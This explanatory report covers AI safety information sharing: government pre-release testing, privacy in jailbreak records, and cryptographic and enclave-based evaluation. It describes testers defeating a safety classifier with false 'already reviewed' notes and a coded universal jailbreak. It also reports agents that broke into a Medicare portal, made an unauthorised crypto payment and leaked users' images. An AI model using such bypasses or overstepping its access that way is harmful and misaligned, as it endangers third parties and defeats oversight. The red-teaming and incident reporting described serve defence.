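### Testing agreements with the US and UK institutes

In the United States, labs usually reach people with classified knowledge through CAISSI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the centre, then called CAISI, in 2024, and it later renegotiated them. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating labs to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

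The agreements let the government test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models. Labs often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where cleared staff can ask questions that they could not send to a company's ordinary service. Government experts can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group that the centre convenes. A lab can therefore deal with one office instead of approaching weapons, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies separately.

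The UK AI Security Institute also tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. In October 2026, its scientists were evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other new models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company gave the two institutes to test its constitutional classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get round Claude's safeguards. The government testers received early versions of the filters, models with every level of protection from none to full, the design of the safeguards, a list of known weaknesses, and the exact rules on which requests to refuse. They could also see the filters' scores as they worked, so they knew at once whether a change to an attack had helped.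 At critical times, the company and the testers were in touch every day.

The testers found that they could completely bypass an early filter by adding false notes to a prompt, such as a claim that a person had already reviewed it. Anthropic fixed the flaw. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak, a technique that works for many harmful requests. This one hid the harmful exchange in a coded form. Anthropic redesigned the safeguard to resist similar attacks too, instead of blocking only that code.

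The testers gave Anthropic working attacks, explanations of why they worked, and advice on what evidence of safety to collect and how to monitor a model in use. None of the flaws Anthropic describes involves a classified fact. Knowledge of intelligence work or weapons may have helped the testers decide what to try, but they could show the engineers a successful attack without revealing that knowledge. Anthropic took a bigger risk with its own secrets than the testers did with theirs, especially with the safeguard's design.

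Labs that never took part in secure testing can benefit a little from general advice based on it, which reveals little about any one lab or test. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the US centre drew on its experience of secure testing to help write ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The practices include watching for unexpected activity and confirming that agents are contained before letting them resume work.

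### How much can a test result reveal?

It is harder to report what weapons information a model can provide than how an attack got past a filter. Information theory gives a rough measure of how much such a report discloses. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten pass-or-fail results can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, so they carry at most ten bits.

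The names of the ten topics may reveal more. If the testers chose them from a public catalogue of 1,000 techniques, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible lists, so the list can carry up to about 78 bits of information. A hostile reader could learn from it which ten techniques worry the government most, even without seeing whether the model passed.

Ten bits can also expose a secret if someone chooses the questions well. For example, you can find a secret number between 1 and 1,024 with ten yes-or-no questions by asking each time whether it is in the upper half of the remaining range. A lab that could send NNSA an unlimited series of slightly different prompts, and learn whether the agency found each one concerning, could map the boundary of what the agency wants to protect. The nuclear project had to give Anthropic some of this information, because the classifier had to roughly match that boundary.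 An agency can limit the danger by checking prompts in batches and restricting the number of rounds.

The testers also have to decide how much detail to send back:

| What the testers return | What the lab can do | What a hostile reader might learn |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | Delay the release or strengthen every safeguard | Whether the model crosses a secret line |
| A verdict on each broad subject | Work on the weak subjects | Which subjects the government tests |
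| The questions that produced dangerous answers | Block those questions and similar ones | Which methods the government thinks would work |
| An explanation of why the answers are dangerous | Train the model to avoid the same help in any form | The classified knowledge itself |

In the pathogen case, cleared biologists might read twenty of the model's answers and find that two of them would save an attacker months of work. If they named the two, they would confirm to anyone who saw the report that those methods work. They could instead ask the lab to block the whole subject, which would hide which answers were dangerous, but the model would then also refuse to help students and vaccine researchers.

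For a wider audience, testers can publish overall scores and keep the questions secret. The US centre and the company Scale AI did this with DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were generally right about half the time, while the best reached roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Secrecy can improve a test even if nothing in it is classified. Scale says it withheld the questions because models learn widely distributed tests, which makes their scores meaningless.

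### The classified test of hacking ability

The United States is applying a similar approach to cyberattacks, with much more secrecy. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, on terms that protect their intellectual property and confidential information. The order doesn't authorise officials to require this.

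Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". They have reason to be careful, because even the label "covered" gives a clue to the secret threshold. Outsiders who knew that the NSA had designated one model but not a slightly weaker one could estimate the threshold by running public hacking tests on both. Each further designation would narrow the estimate.

That doesn't explain why the rules of the scheme are secret too. The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The government could probably explain how long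 it keeps a model and who may use the model without helping anyone hack a computer.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and suitable technical staff. Unlike private evaluators, these centres don't depend on money from AI developers, but they may be less willing to contradict the government agencies that fund them. Involving them would still give a second group of experts a chance to find mistakes, though it would take some time and money.

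### Scarce experts and voluntary access

Few people understand both AI models and the secret details of weapons, and fewer still have clearance. NNSA needed a year of testing before it began building a safeguard with Anthropic for one subject in one company's models. The US centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has lost staff and, in November 2026, had no permanent director.

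Outsiders can't repeat a classified test, so they have to trust the people who ran it, which is harder when those people publish nothing. By August, the US centre had stopped releasing its reports on AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither side can use the centre's recent findings as evidence, because they are unpublished.

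Outsiders can check some results indirectly. When the government testers gave Anthropic an attack that worked, the engineers could try it themselves without trusting anyone's judgement. But if testers conclude that a model's answers reveal too much about nuclear weapons, the lab may have to accept that without seeing the reasons. Independent researchers could give a sample of unclassified questions to several teams of cleared experts and publish how often the teams agreed on which answers were dangerous. That would show whether the experts' judgement is consistent, though not whether it is correct.

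The institutes also need permission to test models, and both labs and governments can refuse it. The UK institute said in September that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. Reports that month claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that he was very confident of being able to test the latest models. But he told reporters, according to The Indian Express, that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

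The labs that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Private auditors can't use classified knowledge in their tests unless the government gives them security clearances and tells them what to look for.

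## How can personal data be kept out of what is shared?

Few safety files contain classified facts, but many contain personal data, because attacks happen in conversations that users write. A lab's staff can recognise personal data without a security clearance. But they have to decide how much they can remove while keeping the file useful, and they can't always foresee who might recognise a person from what is left.

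### Where personal data enters safety work

The record of a jailbreak is usually a conversation. In the pathogen case, rival labs need only the user's requests, so the lab sharing the record can remove the remarks about an employer and an illness without weakening the warning.

A lab can't remove a suspected attacker's account details from a warning to other labs, because the warning is meant to share them. A second lab can use an email address or a payment card to find the same person among its own customers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use such details to build profiles of attackers, but the Forum's public description of its rules doesn't mention personal data. A mistaken entry could cause an innocent researcher to lose access to several companies' models at once.

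Evidence of an incident can also include other people's records. When an agent breaks into a computer system, the log of its actions may contain copies of what it found there, and the people in those records may never have used the lab's product. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that found publicly available details of a cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it without permission. A transcript that quoted those details would let any reader make payments from the wallet too.

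### The break-in at the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's researchers asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicines in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 July, but the government's documents and the prime minister's account put it in June.

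The files probably held no personal data. OpenAI told Information Age, for *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. OpenAI based this on its own reading of its logs, but the government, which knew what it kept on the portal, also described the contents as non-sensitive statistics. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, though the investigation was continuing.

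News of the break-in travelled slowly:

| Date in 2026 | Who learned of it |
|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, during a review of billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the national cyber security centre |
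| About 18 September | The responsible minister |
| 19–20 September | The prime minister and his office |
| 22 September | Officials get a technical briefing from OpenAI |
| 24 September | The public |

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the incident and four more to report it, and then sent the report to an email address that nobody was watching closely. Privacy doesn't explain this delay. OpenAI's email shows that a lab can describe an incident in detail without passing on anyone's records. In it, OpenAI explained that the model had run commands on the server without a password, read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI offered the supporting evidence separately, in a briefing.

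The same two steps would work if an agent had copied patients' files. The agency already holds those files, so it could see the originals and work out whom to warn. Other labs would need only the agent's commands, with invented records in place of the real ones.

Australian law did not require OpenAI to report the incident. In November, Albanese accepted a review's recommendation to make such reports compulsory, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament they would welcome such a law. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027.

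### Removing names

Deleting names, addresses and account numbers is easy, and software can do most of it, but the remaining text can still identify the person. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries with a number in place of each user's name. Two *New York Times* reporters, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller, identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a widow in Lilburn, Georgia, from her searches for local businesses and for people who shared her surname.

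Conversations with a chatbot are often longer and more personal than searches. Language models have also made this kind of detective work cheaper. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave models comments written by Reddit users and asked them to infer facts such as the writer's location, age and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Such facts don't name the writer, but a few of them together may fit only one person, as the small laboratory and rare organism might in the pathogen case.

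A photograph of a face can also identify someone, even with its metadata removed. OpenAI removes names, contact details and metadata from consumer data before training on it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI has a rogue AI problem* reports that, according to people familiar with OpenAI's practices who spoke to Reuters, this process doesn't always remove everything that identifies a user. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, report that the company declined to say whether the images identified real people.

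Removing names also left the affected users without a warning. OpenAI said it couldn't notify them because its technical approach and privacy policy prevented it from linking the images back to them, as PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) reports. A stranger could still have identified someone in the images by recognising their face.

### Summaries and totals

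A summary protects personal data better than deleting details from the original conversation, because the lab writes new text with only what the recipient needs. For example, the lab could report that a user posed as a vaccine researcher and moved in small steps from questions about storage to questions about growth conditions. But a jailbreak may depend on its exact wording, and a summary may lose the part that works. The lab can test whether the wording matters by rewriting the conversation around an invented person and trying it on its own model. If the rewritten attack still succeeds, rival labs lose little by not seeing the original.

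Totals reveal less about each person than individual records do. "Forty users tried this attack last month" includes nothing those users wrote. But a total over a small group can still expose someone, and so can two totals whose groups differ by one person. Suppose a lab reports 12 attempts from a university, and later reports that 11 of them came from outside one department. Anyone who knows that the department has a single member can work out that this person made one attempt. Labs often refuse to publish totals for groups below a minimum size, which prevents the simplest disclosures but doesn't stop someone from subtracting one large group's total from another's.

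### Hashing

A lab can't use totals to find out whether a suspended attacker has opened an account elsewhere, so labs may use hashing instead. A hash function converts any text into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good hash function. Two labs could therefore hash the phone numbers of suspended users and look for matches without exchanging the numbers themselves.

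The recipient can reverse the hashing by guessing. There are about ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can hash all of them in ten seconds and look up every entry on the list. In 2014, New York City released taxi trip records with hashed licence numbers. The numbers followed a few known patterns, so a software developer soon recovered them all.

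Adding secret random text to each phone number before hashing it stops outsiders from guessing the number. But both labs need the same text for their hashes to match, so each can still guess the other's entries. Hashing works much better for long random strings, such as the keys that programs use to log in. A key of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and the same computer would need about 10²² years to try them all. For phone numbers, labs need a cryptographic method of comparing lists that doesn't let either side test guesses on its own.

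### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on what a published statistic can reveal about any one person. The method adds random noise to the statistic, in an amount based on how much one person's data could change the result. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced the approach in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006).

Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the procedure that produces the published answer. M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible answers,

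P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

In other words, no answer becomes much more or less likely because one person is in the data. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but needs more noise.

Suppose 40 users tried the pathogen attack last month. The lab counts each user once, so one person can change the total by at most 1. With ε = 0.5, the lab draws noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero, whose scale is 1/0.5 = 2. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8, and stays within 6 of zero about 95% of the time.

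The lab might then report 43. A recipient who knows the scale of the noise can conclude that the true number is probably between 37 and 49. That is enough to see that the attack involves more than one person but not thousands.

Now suppose the recipient suspects a particular graduate student, puts the chance of guilt at 50%, and somehow knows what every other user did. The exact total would reveal whether the student was guilty. If noise is added, the answer can change the odds of guilt by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, so it can raise the chance to at most about 62%.

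This protection weakens as the lab publishes more totals. If it publishes ten monthly totals with the same parameter, a user who appears in all of them has a combined ε of 5, and the same suspicion could rise from 50% to above 99%. A person with ten accounts loses protection in the same way if the lab counts each account as a separate user.

Small numbers are a bigger problem for safety work. If only two people tried the attack, noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 hides whether anyone did. Better software can't fix this, because the privacy guarantee requires that no single person change the answer much. Differential privacy therefore suits reports on trends, but a warning about one user's discovery needs a rewritten example.

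### Studying chats without reading them

Labs also want to find misuse that they haven't thought to count. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described a system for this in *Clio* (2024). Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups that come from too few accounts, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see the groups without having to read the conversations.

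Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, against about 5% for random guessing. Their own audit found very little private information in the final descriptions. In real use, Clio revealed a network of accounts producing search engine spam. No single conversation looked like a violation, so a filter that checked them one at a time would have missed the pattern.

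Clio protects privacy with several imperfect filters, with no mathematical limit on what can get through. In *Cliopatra* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz attacked a reconstruction of Clio using invented medical chats as targets. They planted conversations designed to be grouped with a target's chat and to draw its details into Clio's description of the group. An attacker who knew a target's basic demographics and one symptom could extract the medical history in 39% of cases. A real attacker would also need to see Clio's output, which Anthropic mostly keeps internal. A lab would lose that protection if it sent the descriptions to other companies.

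*Urania* (2025), by Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, presents a stronger design. The system groups chats with differential privacy and picks keywords for each group through noisy counts. A language model then writes each group's description from the keywords alone, without access to the conversations, so it can't repeat them. The descriptions are less detailed as a result, and unusual topics may disappear altogether.

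For *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI used software to remove personal details from a sample of messages and a model to sort them by topic and purpose, so the researchers never read users' messages. To check the labels, they compared the model with human readers on a public set of chats. The model and the readers agreed well on whether a message was about work but poorly on whether the user was satisfied. A lab that counted attacks this way would need to publish a similar check, because sorting errors could easily exceed the noise added for privacy.

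### What European law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not cover truly anonymous information, so it does not restrict sharing the total of 43 users. Australia takes a similar approach. MLex's *I-MED, Harrison.ai, Annalise.ai won't be probed over privacy claims* (2025) reports that the Australian privacy regulator closed its inquiries into a radiology company that had shared patient data with AI developers. The regulator concluded that the company had de-identified the data well enough that it was no longer personal information.

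The legal status of hashed or coded records is less certain. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025, in a case about coded comments sent to the consultancy Deloitte, that such records may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. They remain personal data for the sender, who can identify the people in them. A list of hashed phone numbers would probably be personal data for the recipient too, because recovering the numbers takes only ten seconds.

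If the file does contain personal data, the lab needs a legal basis for sharing it. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which requires that the lab or the recipient has a lawful and real purpose, that sharing the data is necessary for that purpose, and that the person's interests and rights don't outweigh it. Preventing a biological attack easily meets the first condition. Most cases depend on the second, because sharing the original isn't necessary if the lab could send a rewritten example instead.

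Safety justifies sharing a person's identity when the identity itself matters. Under the GDPR's preamble, sharing personal data for network security is a legitimate interest to the extent that it is strictly necessary and proportionate, and so is reporting possible crimes or threats to public security to the authorities. A lab that discovers a user's plan to release a pathogen can therefore usually give the police the user's name. It would have a weaker case for giving the name to competitors, unless there were signs that the user was trying their models too.

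Health data, including the user's remark about an illness, can be shared only on one of a short list of further grounds, such as explicit consent or a specific law on substantial public interest. Safety alone isn't enough to justify sharing it. A public authority also can't rely on legitimate interests for its official tasks, so a government institute that wants users' chats needs another basis, normally a task set out in law.

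Sending personal data outside the EU requires a further step. The European Commission can declare that a country protects data adequately, and in 2023 it did so for American companies that join the Data Privacy Framework. For other recipients, a lab typically signs standard contract clauses and checks that local law won't stop the recipient from following them. The Commission has made no such declaration for China. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, partly because the company had not shown that European users' data was safe from Chinese law when staff in China could open it. The rules make exceptions for emergencies and important public interests, but these don't suit a regular exchange.

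### American and Chinese limits on sending data abroad

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share threat data if they first remove irrelevant personal details. But a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts transfers of bulk sensitive data to six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. For example, the rule covers health or financial data on more than 10,000 Americans, and data on more than 100,000 Americans that combines certain identifiers, such as names linked to device numbers.

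Unlike the GDPR, the rule applies even if a company has anonymised or encrypted the records. The American government worries that a rival state could combine them with other data or break the protection later. An American lab therefore can't sell or license a large archive of health-related chats to a Chinese lab, even if it removes the names and says the purpose is safety. The rule targets commercial transactions, so its effect on an unpaid exchange between labs is less clear. A warning about one jailbreak or a list of 500 suspicious accounts would fall far below the thresholds. The rule also exempts the official business of the US government, which should cover most of what officials send through an incident channel.

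Chinese law makes sharing harder for a Chinese lab. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 has no general basis like legitimate interests, so without consent the lab would need one of the law's specific grounds, such as an emergency that threatens someone's life or health. Sending data abroad generally also requires a security assessment by the internet regulator, an approved certification or a standard contract. Since March 2024, companies have been exempt from this requirement if they export non-sensitive information about fewer than 100,000 people in a year. This exemption would cover most warnings about individual attackers.

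That exemption doesn't extend to "important data", meaning information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. Exporting important data requires a security assessment even if it includes no personal data. A report on how an agent entered a Chinese power company's network might well count as important data. Another provision forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese lab could share a synthetic jailbreak with an American lab more easily than evidence from a serious incident, for which it would probably have to go through its government.

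## Can cryptography and secure hardware replace trust?

A lab that can't send a file to a rival, or to another country, may still be able to answer a question about it. An evaluator who wants to know how a model scores on a test doesn't need its weights. Two labs comparing their suspended users want to learn only which ones they share. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structured transparency" for this aim of letting each party learn only the answer that everyone agreed to reveal.

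A computation on confidential data has to meet five requirements. The inputs must stay private while a program works on them, and the output must not reveal them. Each side must be able to check that the other entered genuine data and that the program calculated the output correctly. The parties must also agree on who can change the rules. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues don't present any one technique as a complete solution, and each of the four tools below still requires some trust.

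| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What the parties still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | One side's model and the other side's test | A score, or the model's answers | The chip maker, the guards around the machine and the software inside it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A secret model and a test that its owner can read | Proof that the model earned a stated score | The mathematics and the proof software |
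| Multi-party computation | A secret list from each lab | The entries on both lists | That each lab entered its real list |
| Verification of computing use | Records from a state's data centres | Whether the chips did only what the state declared | That the state declared every data centre, and that nobody rigged the equipment |

### A secret test of a secret model

An evaluator that sends its questions through a lab's ordinary service has to trust the lab not to keep them. Questions can also end up in training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of them. The evaluator could ask for a copy of the model instead, but labs rarely give one to an outsider.

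A secure enclave is a part of a processor that runs a program on data which the machine's operator cannot read, and can prove which program ran. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a key for signing messages. The test then works like this:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts the agreed software on it.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the software and signs it. Both parties check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and the hash against the software they agreed on. This step is called attestation.
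3. The lab sends its model and the evaluator sends its questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
4. The software runs the test and releases the agreed result.
5. The machine shuts down and destroys the keys.

In the second step, both parties must be able to read the software, but the code that runs a frontier model is often a trade secret too. Trask, Messing and colleagues suggest letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only basic operations from a public list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

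*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial, in 2024. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic tested GPT-2, a public model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. The trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The machines needed 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that neither side had a real secret at stake.

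*Attestable Audits*, by a Cambridge team (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), tested a larger model on cheaper hardware. The team ran a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, in an Amazon enclave and gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs such models. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the GPU. The team puts the extra cost over the GPU at 21.7 times, but that figure matches an ordinary processor without an enclave. The team's prices imply about 48 times with the enclave.

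Most of the slowdown came from not using a GPU. On the same number of processor cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than ordinary software. Nvidia's H100, a GPU widely used for AI, now has its own enclave mode. Trask, Messing and colleagues put its overhead below 5%, a figure they took from an Nvidia blog post and didn't measure themselves.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. AVERI, an auditing research institute, used prompts that no model had ever processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test on content that is harmful in Singapore.

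This is a real advance on GPT-2 and five rows, but AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal. Google owned the model, ran the cloud that hosted the enclave, and signed and verified the attestation report. Some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection because rewriting it with public components would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild one part of the system software to check its hash. Trask, Messing and colleagues disclose all of these limits, which AVERI accepted, but they don't publish the scores. The enclave also released the model's answers, not just a score, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them.

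Flash-Lite is also small enough to run on a single H100 card with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such cards and protected links between them. The organisers of the 2024 pilot warn that the timing of traffic between cards could reveal how a model works. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), published before the Google test, judged that enclave methods had to become significantly more efficient before they could suit frontier systems. NIST is working with OpenMined on confidential tests and intends to use the results in voluntary standards.

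Attackers have broken enclaves several times. De Meulemeester and colleagues altered the small chip that tells a processor how large a memory module is, so that two addresses led to the same memory. Their attack used equipment costing about $10 and defeated the protections of AMD's enclaves until AMD issued a fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory connection. They extracted signing keys from up-to-date Intel machines, which let them forge attestations.

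Both attacks require physical access to the machine, which its owner has. Chip makers usually don't promise to protect against such attacks. A cloud provider that can extract the keys with a cheap device may not need the chip maker's help to read the data, although Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that the two would have to collude. The parties could reduce this risk by putting the server in a room that neither can enter alone.

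### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it doesn't depend on a chip maker. To prove a score, a lab first publishes a commitment to its model, a short string calculated from the weights that fixes them without revealing them. The evaluator sends the questions and the scoring rule only after the lab has done this. The lab then runs the test and produces a proof that the committed weights gave these answers and that the answers earn the stated score. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof, even years later.

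The lab has to read the questions to answer them, so the test is no longer secret afterwards. But the lab can't have trained the committed model on questions it received later.

It seems odd that someone could check a huge calculation without repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a lab claims that A × B = C, where each table has 4,096 rows and columns. Doing the sum again takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications. In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that a checker can pick a random column of numbers r and test whether

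A × (B × r) = C × r.

This takes about 50 million multiplications. If all arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so that only remainders count, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. For a prime of about 2.1 billion, that is less than once in two billion attempts. Modern proofs apply related random checks to numbers the lab has committed to, so the checker doesn't need the weights. Random masks then keep the lab's replies from revealing anything about the weights.

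These methods have become much faster. In January 2025, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) estimated in *TopLoc* that proving a 2,000-token answer by an earlier method would take about 23 days. The next table compares two systems from November 2026 with zkLLM, a 2024 system whose timings come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) presents his own system and describes Anthropic's FlashProve.

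| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second, for batches of 24 passages | Yes |

At Sable's speed, a test with 1,000 answers of 4,096 tokens would take about 26 hours on one GPU and cost around $64. A lab could easily afford that for a safety test, but proving every answer its model gives customers would be much more expensive, because a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation.

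FlashProve comes closest to a frontier model in size, but by default each proof covers only one token, the most likely next token after a 1,024-token passage. An optional mode checks a whole stored reply by a looser rule. Frontier labs keep the size of their models secret, though Trask, Messing and colleagues describe models growing beyond trillions of parameters. Frontier models may also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools before they answer.

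The proofs from both new systems also apply to a slightly different model from the original. Ordinary chips round numbers in ways that vary from run to run, so the provers replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard text, Sable's version produced the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time, and FlashProve's did so for over 90% of tokens. On two school-style tests, the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. A lab could serve the whole-number version to its customers, with some loss of accuracy, and Solberg has written software for this.

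*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the lab's normal service unchanged and proves random samples of its work. If half the work is false, each sample has a one-in-two chance of exposing it, and ten samples all miss it once in 1,024 times. A dishonest lab might retry until it drew lucky samples, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ retries and takes 105 samples from each of three groups, which reduces the lab's chance of success to about 2⁻⁴⁰. The default setting still tolerates cheating on just under half of the work. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the largest model in its headline timings for complete proofs is far smaller than Llama 4.

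Other spot checks need less computation but have their own limits. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves sampled layers of models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, though its result at that size comes from a single run. The proof proposed in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes milliseconds to verify but has to include some of the model's weights.

Researchers are also trying to prove how a lab trained a model, so that the lab could show it had filtered out dangerous biology texts. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a time of 130.6 seconds for the main parts of the calculation on one 512-token sample, for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, one machine would need about 80,000 years to cover a training run on ten trillion tokens, so checkers would have to pick a few samples at random.

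### Comparing two lists of suspects

In a zero-knowledge proof, one party holds all the secrets, whereas in secure multi-party computation, several parties each hold a secret and jointly calculate an answer from all of them. In the usual textbook example, two millionaires find out who is richer without either disclosing a bank balance.

Labs have a more practical use for it. Suppose two labs each have a list of 1,000 suspicious accounts, identified by phone number, and three numbers are on both lists. Hashing doesn't protect phone numbers, which are too easy to guess. A method called private set intersection does:

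1. Each lab converts its phone numbers into elements of an agreed mathematical group, using the same public hash function, and shuffles them.
2. Lab A raises each of its elements to a secret power a and sends the results to lab B. Lab B does the same with a secret power b.
3. Each lab raises the elements it received to its own secret power and returns them in the same order.
4. Both labs compare the two lists of results.

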